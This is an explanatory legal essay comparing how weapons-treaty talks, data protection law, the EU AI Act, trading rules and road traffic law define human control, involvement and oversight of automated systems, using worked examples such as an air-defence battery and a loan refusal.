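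Pakistan traced its remaining disagreement with the United States to the difference between care and capacity. Care is a standard of conduct that a careful commander meets even if the weapon cannot respond to any command, while capacity is an ability to act that depends on the weapon as well as the commander.

### The word and the measures

A state's preference for "control" or "judgement" is a poor guide to how many restrictions it accepts. China wanted human control to be the core of the paragraph and regarded judgement as part of control. But it had concerns about the limits on an operation's scale, duration and area, and asked the group to keep only the limit on types of targets. It also worried that the restriction on changing a weapon's mission parameters could lead to constant human control.

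Russia likewise calls human control an important element in complying with IHL. It told the preparatory meeting in September that states should decide for themselves what forms and methods of human control to use, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. A state could accept "human control" on these terms without changing what its forces do.

The United States, which had refused the term, named three measures that it considers always necessary under IHL: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. The draft required that those responsible "can" limit a weapon's effects. The American delegate asked for stronger language, objecting that IHL requires people to limit those effects as necessary, not just to be able to. However, the United States wanted to qualify deactivation and intervention in a running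 system with "to the extent feasible".

Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgement" sets no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct human control. Australia and Israel also told the group that control is a means of complying with IHL and not a separate obligation.

### Control over effects

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for IHL, takes a position between these views. It holds that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but agrees that IHL does not necessarily require them to control the weapon itself directly. The ICRC derives the requirement to control effects from existing rules, under which those who use a weapon must be able to anticipate, direct and limit what it does.

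On this view, an artillery shell raises no problem of control, even though nobody can steer it after it is fired, because the crew chose where it would land and know roughly how large the explosion will be. An autonomous weapon that may strike any of a hundred vehicles over two days is harder to keep within the law, even if it has a stop button, because its user does not know which vehicles it will strike or who will be near them.

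The ICRC therefore regards the measures on the list as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, though the details vary from case to case. It also wants to confine such weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. This would exclude a school building that troops have occupied, since the building can become civilian again while the weapon is still searching. ICRC (2026), a working paper published before the final session, also recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly.

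Australia, Canada and Israel did not accept that every measure is always required. The ICRC's view is stricter than theirs, but it does not require anyone to watch the weapon continuously.

### An air-defence battery

Singapore gave the group a hypothetical case to show why human control throughout an operation is impossible. An air-defence system may have only seconds to respond to incoming threats, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Adding some details to the case makes it more useful for comparing the proposals.

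Suppose an air-defence battery protects a harbour by shooting down fast incoming objects without human approval for each shot. At six in the morning, an officer checks the planned civilian flights, sets the speed, course and area that define a target, and switches the battery on for twelve hours. A missile would arrive fifteen seconds after detection. At nine, air-traffic controllers call to say that a business jet in distress is about to cross the area, fast enough to fit the target profile.

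The battery is a LAWS under the December draft, even though the officer set the parameters and the weapon is defensive. The chair's explanation of the adopted definition supports the same conclusion. He told delegations that the definition depends on a system's capabilities, not its purpose, and that it still covers a system that picks its own targets from a class, such as incoming missiles.

At six, the officer satisfies most of the proposals, because she has exercised judgement and limited the battery's effects by restricting its area, duration and targets. Israel would count those settings and the activation as ways of exercising judgement. Sri Lanka would object, because it opposed the word "indirectly" and wanted continuous oversight, although it acknowledged the practical difficulties. Article 36's 2013 test is harder to apply. If each interception is a separate attack, no person started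 any of them by a positive action. If the whole twelve hours are one attack, the officer started it, but with information that was out of date by nine.

The proposals differ in what they require after the telephone call. Under the chair's proviso, as Pakistan read it, the officer's determination at six might be enough. Norway considered a determination before activation sometimes enough, but not always. It cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims. The article requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians and to suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The crew must therefore be able to pause the battery before the jet arrives. Israel's preferred wording does not require this, but it does require the use of the weapon to comply with IHL, and leaving the battery on after the call would be hard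 to defend.

If a real missile appears and the battery has already fired its interceptor, a crew that must be able to intervene "throughout the operation" would need to be able to call the interceptor back, perhaps with two seconds left. Finland observed that every weapon system has a point of no return. Norway replied to Singapore that the Irish idea does not demand constant direct control, because it only requires that people can apply a judgement to the system whenever the law requires them to make one. Norway proposed wording that mentioned changing circumstances instead. These states therefore need not disagree about the hardest part of Singapore's example.

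The American and Norwegian positions still differ over a battery that has no off switch. Under the American qualification, the crew would have to take only feasible measures, and pausing the battery at nine might not be one. Under Norway's wording, a state could not lawfully put the crew in that position if the law might require them to reconsider. The United States could answer that the duty to limit civilian harm already obliges commanders to close the airspace or switch the battery on for shorter periods. But it is unclear whether a state may buy a weapon that makes intervention impossible and then rely on that impossibility. Human Rights Watch reports that references to design and development were dropped, which makes the question harder to answer from the adopted text.

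The jet example is realistic, since Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. An off switch helps only if someone answers the telephone and believes the caller.

### What follows if control is missing

The wording agreed in Geneva concerns compliance with IHL and gives the families of the dead no right to compensation if the battery destroys the jet. Under the December draft's provisions on responsibility, states should ensure individual accountability, investigate possible violations and take appropriate action, but the provisions contain nothing on payments to victims. A state that violates IHL may owe compensation under older rules, including Article 91 of Additional Protocol I. It would owe this because of the violation, not because human control was lacking, and states normally bring such claims against each other.

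The report is not a treaty, so a state that ignores it does not break a new rule. In the view of Australia, Israel and Turkey, using a battery that had no off switch but hit only missiles would not have broken any rule. Human Rights Watch wanted an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack human control, which could make the same battery unlawful even before it was fired.

A lack of control does not release a state from responsibility either. A state answers for its own armed forces in any case, and the "effective control" test for rebel groups determines only whether it answers for other people's acts. The responsibility of individuals is less certain. Panama argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime, and Sri Lanka pointed out that criminal liability depends on intent and knowledge. An officer who set reasonable limits at six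 and never heard the telephone may have had neither intent nor knowledge. The December draft states that responsibility cannot pass to machines, which rules out blaming the battery but does not identify a guilty person.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties took up the report at their Seventh Review Conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

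The parties agreed to two more years of work. Some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so the experts will "develop" an instrument, or "elaborate" one in the Los Angeles Times report. They will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the CCW, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate one.

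States that want a treaty sooner have other options. Under the CCW, a majority of the parties can require a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and Just Security's backgrounder said in August that there was probably a majority for this. But the parties customarily decide by consensus and would presumably do so at the conference too. States could also move the negotiations to the UN General Assembly or set up their own process, probably without some of the states that have the most advanced weapons.

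If the phrase from September appears in a binding protocol, a court may have to decide whether "control" without an adjective includes a machine's control of itself. If it appears in a declaration instead, each government will decide this for its own forces, much as Russia proposed.

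## Human involvement and human oversight in decisions about people

Civilian laws on automated decisions mostly refer to human "involvement", "intervention" or "oversight" rather than "control". In data protection law, a person's involvement affects whether the rules on automated decisions apply, while the EU AI Act makes human oversight a duty.

### "Based solely on automated processing"

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that Article 22(1) of the GDPR applies only when there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for a person or affects that person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

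The Court held that Article 22(1), though worded as a "right", lays down a prohibition in principle, which a company can infringe even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The Court expects any law that authorises automated decisions to provide the same three safeguards.

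If "solely" were read literally, a company could avoid the prohibition by having an employee click "confirm" on every file. European regulators therefore require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. A junior clerk who understands credit scores but has no power to depart from them would not meet this requirement, nor would a branch manager who has that power but doesn't know what the score measures. If an employee routinely applies the computer's result without any real influence on it, regulators still treat the decision as solely automated.

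This differs from the causal definition by Baum and Laux, who count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine". Under their definition, the employee who clicks "confirm" is in the loop, even though that click does not count as human involvement under Article 22.

### When the score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

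The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision. If SCHUFA had been right that it had not decided anything, the agency would not have owed OQ this information. The lender might have owed it to her but generally would not have known how the score was calculated. To close this gap, the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it chooses whether to enter into a contract with the person.

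The referring court in Wiesbaden had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was insufficient. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the Court of Justice relied on this finding. The judgment therefore doesn't make every score a decision. A bank that lent to half of the applicants with poor scores would be a different case, and so might a telephone company that used the same scores only to set a deposit.

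The Court's approach can also lead to a different result from the regulators' test, because the Court looks at how much weight the score carries, while the regulators look at the reviewer's powers. Suppose a bank's loan officers are well trained and free to ignore the score, but agree with it 98 times out of 100. The bank's refusals may then involve a human in the regulators' sense, while the agency's scores still count as automated decisions. The agency would need an exception for its scoring, even though a competent person at the bank made the final decision.

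### The risk team in Kraków

Courts in Amsterdam have had to decide whether particular reviewers did enough. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers wanted to know what data the company had used. The district court accepted Uber's explanation that software only flagged suspicious activity, which a specialised team then investigated. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's summary, deactivation required a unanimous decision by two employees, which the court regarded as "meaningful human intervention".

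The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Uber maintained that members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, it had not shown that their work was much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. Uber also could not point to examples of drivers whom the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block, and whose case it had then decided based on that conversation. Eurofound's database entry *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* describes the outcome as a rejection of Uber's "human in the loop" argument. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers.

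The two courts disagreed more about how much evidence is needed to show human involvement than about what human involvement means. The district court accepted a description of the procedure, whereas the appeal court wanted evidence of how the procedure had worked in actual cases. Requiring two people to agree is no stronger a safeguard than requiring one person's approval if both only confirm what the software found.

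In related rulings on the same day, the appeal court treated several processes at Uber and its competitor Ola as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices and calculating fraud probability scores. The Ola drivers had asked for their fraud scores, their "earning profile" and information on how the company allocated journeys. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of that appeal, the main question was whether such decisions affected the drivers significantly. Nobody reviews every allocation of a taxi ride, so the dispute had shifted from the second condition of Article 22, that the decision is solely automated, to the third, that its effect is significant.

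In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for the same conduct, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator CNIL. The case began with a complaint that a human rights association filed in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. It concerned temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in these decisions. If the authority is right to treat a temporary block as a decision of its own, a careful investigation afterwards cannot make up for the lack of human involvement, because the driver has already lost several days' income.

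Uber says that its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The company also faces a collective claim from WIE International, a Dutch foundation, which argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating trips.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop the change.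 Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament had yet to adopt its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The 2016 wording applies until the Council and Parliament agree on a new one.

### The British and Californian tests

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A to 22D have since replaced Article 22 in the UK version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced these articles, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now rests solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's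 characteristics.

The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers may make regulations describing cases in which human involvement is or is not meaningful. Wilson and colleagues mention that the UK's Information Commissioner had already insisted that human input in decision support must be meaningful. The new wording therefore mostly puts existing guidance into law.

The British test for human involvement is almost the same as the European one. The larger change is that failing it has milder consequences in the UK. In the EU, a significant decision without human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK it is generally lawful, provided the organisation tells the person about it and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter UK rules remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data.

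California has gone further in spelling out what a reviewer does. Its privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a human decision-maker must

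- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision,
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any of these is missing, the business must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and usually let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who meets much the same requirements. In California, a competent reviewer involved before the decision thus takes the business outside the rules, while one who hears appeals afterwards is one way for it to comply with them.

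The three requirements are easier to apply than the word "meaningful". A company can check whether its staff see anything apart from the score, and a regulator can ask for the training materials. But the requirements don't address how much weight the reviewer gives to the output, so a Californian loan officer who meets all three can follow the score every time without bringing the decision under the rules. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision because its output is a key factor in it. In 2025 the regulator removed this provision, which would have been close to the SCHUFA judgment.

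### Oversight under the AI Act

In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, the compliance consultant Bauer (2026) describes the duty of effective oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act as a standard of capability, meaning that a human must be able to override the system but does not have to be present. Article 14(4) divides this capability into five abilities, which the provider (usually the developer) must make possible as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

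- **Understanding and monitoring.** The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to notice when it behaves unexpectedly. If a credit model learned mainly from the records of salaried employees, they need to know that it may misjudge the self-employed.
- **Awareness of automation bias.** They must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. A provider can warn them of this tendency and design the screen so as not to encourage it, but it can't install awareness.
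- **Interpretation.** They must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 60 could mean a 60% chance of repayment, a rank among all applicants or just a number on an arbitrary scale.
- **Disregarding and reversing.** They must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse what it produces.
- **Stopping.** They must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

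The last two abilities, overriding a decision and stopping the system, are easily confused. Overriding helps one applicant, while stopping the system protects everyone who would have applied in the next hour. The five abilities don't all have to belong to the same person. A loan clerk plausibly needs to be able to override a decision, and a risk manager who sees the refusal rate double overnight needs to be able to stop the system.

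Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, although the German version of the rule is slightly narrower. The law may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is deemed disproportionate. According to the Act's recitals, the two people may work for different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and it is enough for the system to log their verifications automatically. In Baum and Laux's terms, this check is a gate, because the organisation may not act on an identification without it, while the abilities in Article 14(4) are mostly switches, which someone may never need to use.

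Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. The deployer must generally tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

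European regulators also use the words "competence" and "authority" for Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank may employ the same loan officer to meet both this requirement and the AI Act's. Under the GDPR, having a competent loan officer takes the bank's refusals out of the rule on automated decisions, whereas under the AI Act the bank remains subject to the Act's requirement and the officer is part of how it complies.

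Baum and Laux warn about combining the two roles. If the loan officer who signs each refusal also oversees the system, she has to notice faults in a process she is part of. Their definitions allow one person to hold both roles, but Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem. One remedy would be for a colleague to examine samples of her files, including ones where she and the software agreed.

It is also hard to tell whether a deployer has provided real oversight. Bauer points out that a regulator can see that a bank assigned and trained someone for the task, but that these are poor signs of whether that person could catch an error. The experiments on automation bias give some support to this concern.

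The high-risk rules are not yet in force for credit, employment and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release of 16 June, announced that Parliament had approved the amendments, and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates their adoption to 29 June. The new date for Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to Bauer, and the rules for AI in Annex I products, such as machinery, follow on 2 August 2028.

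The European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1. If the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The Commission also consulted until 23 June 2026 on draft guidelines about which systems count as high-risk. According to Bauer's summary, a company cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who cannot overturn its output. The draft thus applies a test of substance, like the one under Article 22, in determining whether the AI Act's duties apply.

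### Limits and kill switches in financial trading

Human oversight is especially difficult at trading firms because their software may send thousands of orders in the time it takes a person to read one. Regulators require firms to use software that enforces limits before an order leaves the firm, and to have a way to stop all orders. They have never relied on a person to review each decision.

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers that have access to a stock exchange or give their customers access to it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in 2010, partly because some brokers let customers send orders straight to the market under the brokers' names without any checks. A broker must have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and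 exclusive control", with a narrow exception for some tasks that another broker can do better. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

"Control" here means that the broker alone can set and change the limits, so a customer who wants to trade more cannot raise its own limit. The broker may use software from an independent supplier as long as the broker keeps that power. Control in this sense does not require a human to look at anything. People exercise judgement when they choose and review the limits, much as an officer sets the area and duration for an air-defence battery before switching it on.

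Knight Capital, a large US broker, lacked the limits in August 2012, when a faulty software update led its system to send more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. In its 2013 order against Knight, the first under the rule, the SEC found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Many people at Knight had the authority to intervene, but the firm had no control that would have blocked the orders automatically and no procedure for how staff should respond.

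The EU's technical rules for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, require firms to have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue to which they are connected. To cancel orders selectively, a firm has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. The trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts no later than five seconds after the event. After an algorithm has executed its strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff turns it on again.

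The kill function cancels only orders that nobody has yet accepted. Completed trades stand unless the exchange agrees to undo them, whereas a bank can reconsider a loan refusal the next day. This is one reason why data protection law can rely on human intervention after a decision, while trading rules concentrate on what happens before an order goes out.

### One loan refusal

Suppose a nurse asks a bank for a loan of 12,000 to buy a car, and the same thing happens in Cologne, Leeds and Sacramento. A credit agency gives her a score of 52 out of 100. The bank's machine-learning system, bought from a developer, combines the score with her account history and recommends a refusal, as it does for nearly everyone with a score below 60. A clerk who clears 150 files a day sees the score and the recommendation but not her payslips. He has no power to approve a loan against the recommendation, and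 he confirms the refusal.

Now suppose the bank gives the clerk training, twenty minutes for each file, the payslips and the power to decide either way. He reads everything and still refuses the application.

| Test | Clerk who can only confirm | Clerk who examines the file and decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the bank's refusal | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Outside Article 22 |
| GDPR, the agency's score | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Depends on how strongly the bank still draws on scores |
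| UK, the bank's refusal | Generally lawful, with safeguards | No special safeguards |
| California, from 2027 | Automated, but the rules exempt most lending data | Not automated |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk; the clerk cannot provide the required oversight | High-risk; the clerk can provide part of it |

The bank in Cologne would probably argue that an automated refusal was necessary for entering into a contract. Regulators read "necessary" narrowly and ask whether a less intrusive method would do. The bank may find this test difficult to meet, because it already pays a clerk to open every file and could let him read it properly. The agency has the further problem that it has no contract with the nurse. It could point out that the exception covers a contract with "a data controller", which might include the bank, or rely on a national law or her explicit consent.

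In Leeds, the first clerk's involvement is not meaningful, but the bank may refuse the loan automatically as long as it informs the nurse and gives her a way to contest the refusal before a human. If her account history showed payments to a fertility clinic and the software used them, the decision would rest partly on health data, and the bank would need her explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it, so it is uncertain whether the agency's score would count as a decision there.

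In Sacramento, the nurse would probably have to rely on federal credit law, which entitles her to the reasons for the refusal but not to a human reviewer. The first clerk clearly fails the Californian test, since he can neither see the other relevant information nor change the outcome, and the rules expressly list lending among the significant decisions. But California's privacy statute exempts personal information subject to the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which governs how financial institutions handle customers' data. The exemption covers most of what a bank knows about a loan applicant. An employer that rejected her with similar software would be more likely to come under the Californian rules.

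The AI Act treats creditworthiness scoring as high-risk whichever clerk handles the file. A system that profiles people for a task listed in Annex III is always high-risk, even if a human makes the final decision. The first clerk's weakness therefore doesn't change which rules apply, but it would put the bank in breach of Article 26 unless someone else at the bank could oversee the system and overrule it. The bank could also dismiss both clerks and refuse loans without human approval. That might satisfy the AI Act, provided a trained overseer could reverse refusals and halt the system, but it would bring every refusal back under Article 22 of the GDPR.

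### Token reviewers

Critics object that a threshold based on human involvement rewards companies for adding a person who does nothing. Wilson and colleagues argue that people lose the GDPR's protection as soon as a human takes part, and that outsiders may then learn very little about the system. They cite the policy scholar Ben Green, who warned that human oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm. They see the same incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, because it excluded systems in which a human played a role.

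They overstate the loss somewhat. A person whose file a human has reviewed still has a right of access to their data, and the bank must still process that data fairly. The rules that depend on automation are the prohibition itself, the right to human intervention and the guaranteed information about the system's logic. But those are the rules that matter to someone who wants to know why a computer rated her at 52.

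The usual reply is that the legal test depends on what the reviewer does. The first clerk would not help the bank in Cologne or Leeds, or under California's list. For the same reason, Uber's team in Kraków did not help Uber. On this view, companies have this incentive only if they misunderstand the law or expect to get away with breaking it.

The second possibility is serious. Only the company knows how long its reviewers spend on a file, which documents they open and how often they disagree with the software, while a rejected applicant sees only a signed letter. The Uber drivers succeeded on appeal because the court expected the company to produce evidence of its reviews, and the fine came six years after the first complaint. A substance test works much better if the company must keep records of its reviews and bears the burden of proof. The temptation also depends on what a company gains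 by passing the test. It is strongest in the EU, where failing can make the whole process unlawful, and weaker in the UK, where a company can automate openly and keep a few competent people to handle contested decisions.

None of the tests requires the reviewer to form an opinion independently of the machine. Baum and Laux distinguish people who reach their own judgement and then compare it with the system's from people whose judgement depends on what the system shows them. The second clerk has the payslips, but if he sees a red 52 first, he may read them assuming that the applicant is a bad risk. He would still meet every item on California's list. A bank could, at little cost, have him record a provisional view before the score appears, but no threshold test gives it a reason to do so.

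Substance tests also have the drawback that a more careful review by the clerk leaves the applicant with fewer rights under Article 22. If the second clerk refuses the nurse in Cologne after a careful review, she can't demand that another human look at her case, even though a careful clerk can be wrong. Article 86 of the AI Act partly makes up for this. It entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain harmful decisions and of the main elements of the decision, whether or not a human took part, but it does not entitle them to a second opinion.

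## Driver, keeper and user-in-charge: control of vehicles

A car has always had a driver, and traffic law places most of its duties on that person, from obeying stop signs to staying sober. When software does the driving, lawmakers have to decide which of these duties the person keeps and who takes on the rest.

### What the treaties require

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic of 1968, which binds most of Europe, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver (Article 8(1)) who is able to control it (Article 8(5)). The control rule was the first to cause problems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), the carmakers' association OICA proposed new wording in 2013 because the rule had raised doubts about driver assistance systems.

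The amendment, which took effect in 2016, settled those doubts by accepting a power to override the system as sufficient, but the car still needed a driver.

Article 34bis, which took effect on 14 July 2022 (consolidated treaty text, Overheid.nl, 2022), dealt with that requirement. In the wording that the United Nations circulated, the requirement of a driver "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international ones, and domestic legislation on its operation.

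By using the word "deemed", states agreed to treat the requirement for a driver as met, without agreeing that software is a driver. The explanatory memorandum, which the Finnish government (2021) sent out for consultation, presents this wording as a way to respect the Convention's substantive requirements. The article does not name anyone to take over the driver's duties, so each country has to do that for itself. The UK government (2021) welcomed this freedom because it lets countries develop automated driving and still regulate its safety. The article also applies only in countries that have such rules, so a car that lawfully drives itself in one country may need a driver in another.

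The amendment also provided for control by a machine. Tractatenblad (2021), the Dutch treaty series, prints the new definition of an automated driving system as one that exercises "dynamic control" of a vehicle on a sustained basis. Dynamic control covers the real-time work of moving the vehicle, including steering, watching the road, responding to events and signalling. The road traffic treaty ordinarily uses the term to mean control by a machine, whereas Pakistan objected in the Geneva talks on weapons to a text that might allow a machine to control itself.

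### The British user-in-charge

Britain divides the driver's duties between a person and a company. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car passes the self-driving test if its makers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and it can do so safely and legally. Part of the Act's definition of "autonomously", quoted in the law firm SHMA's commentary *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, is that no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A car that steers well but needs someone to watch the road therefore doesn't qualify.

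The person in such a car is often the user-in-charge. To qualify under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), she must be in the vehicle and "in position to exercise control" of it without controlling it, and a feature authorised for this purpose must be engaged. While these conditions hold, she commits no offence arising from the way the car is driven, so she is not guilty if it jumps a red light or fails to signal.

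In other respects the user-in-charge counts as the driver. The immunity doesn't extend to the driver's condition or qualifications, so she needs a licence and must be sober. It also has four exceptions:

- The car has issued a "transition demand", a request that she take over, and the time allowed for doing so has run out. She remains immune if the offence results from the car breaching certain requirements of its authorisation.
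- The offence concerns where the car has stopped or parked, and she has chosen to leave it there.
- The car has used a road without payment of a toll or charge.
- She has deliberately tampered with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised places or circumstances, or knows that someone else has.

The immunity can continue after the user takes control of the car. Suppose the car swings towards a cyclist and the user grabs the wheel a second before the collision. She stays immune if the collision results from what the car did before she took over and she drove as well as a careful and competent driver would have. In a criminal trial, she must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the relevant time and, in most cases, that the time for taking over had not run out.

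The company behind the system, usually the manufacturer or developer, is the "authorised self-driving entity". According to the law firm CMS's guide, *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Some vehicles, such as those that carry only freight, will need no user-in-charge, but a licensed operator must oversee their journeys.

The Act also uses the phrase "in position to exercise control" to define an offence. Anyone who uses a vehicle on a road with nobody controlling it or in position to do so commits the offence, unless an authorised driverless feature is engaged and a licensed operator oversees the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. A user who climbs into the back seat on the motorway therefore loses her immunity for what the car does from then on and may also commit this offence. She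 still counts as the driver until someone else takes charge or the feature is off, although the Act doesn't treat the car's behaviour as hers if she did not cause it.

The version of the Act published in July 2024 still marked the authorisation scheme as "prospective", meaning not yet in force. In June 2025 the government announced pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and full implementation in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, nobody can rely on the immunity yet.

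### Germany's driver, supervisor and keeper

Under section 1a of the German Road Traffic Act (StVG), in force since 2017, a person who activates a highly or fully automated driving function and uses it to drive remains the driver even while the system steers. Section 1b allows her to turn away from the traffic but requires her to remain ready to perceive ("wahrnehmungsbereit"). She must take over without delay if the system prompts her to, or if she should realise from obvious circumstances that it can no longer drive as intended.

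A German who reads the newspaper while her car drives is therefore a driver acting lawfully, whereas a British user-in-charge is not controlling the car and has an immunity. Often neither would be punished for the car's mistake. The British user needs only to show that she was the user-in-charge and that no exception applies. The German driver's defence is that she was not careless, which raises the question of whether she should have looked up from the newspaper.

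For vehicles that need no driver, a 2021 amendment introduced the "Technische Aufsicht" (technical supervisor), a person who can switch off the vehicle's autonomous function and approve manoeuvres it proposes, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. The supervisor's main duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal, so the law doesn't require anyone to watch the road continuously. In this respect the job resembles that of the supervisor of forty delivery robots after her company installed the alarm.

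Under an ordinance in force since December 2025, a person who drives a car by remote control from a control room is legally its driver, but a technical supervisor in the same room is not if they only approve a manoeuvre and don't carry it out.

Whoever is driving, the vehicle also has a keeper ("Halter"), usually its owner, who can decide how it is used and uses it on their own account. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must pay for injuries and damage arising from the vehicle's operation, regardless of fault, except in cases of force majeure. Liability for deaths and injuries is normally limited to €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated function caused the harm. The keeper of a driverless vehicle must also maintain it and ensure that someone performs the technical supervisor's tasks.

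A keeper's control means having the car at their disposal, much like custody in French law. The keeper does not need to be able to stop the car. A bakery that owns a driverless van is its keeper even if all its staff are asleep when the van sets off. German lawmakers could therefore allow cars without drivers and still leave accident victims with someone to claim from.

### American operators

The United States is a party only to the older road traffic treaty, of 1949, which has no equivalent of Article 34bis. Its states write their own traffic laws and differ on who operates an automated car.

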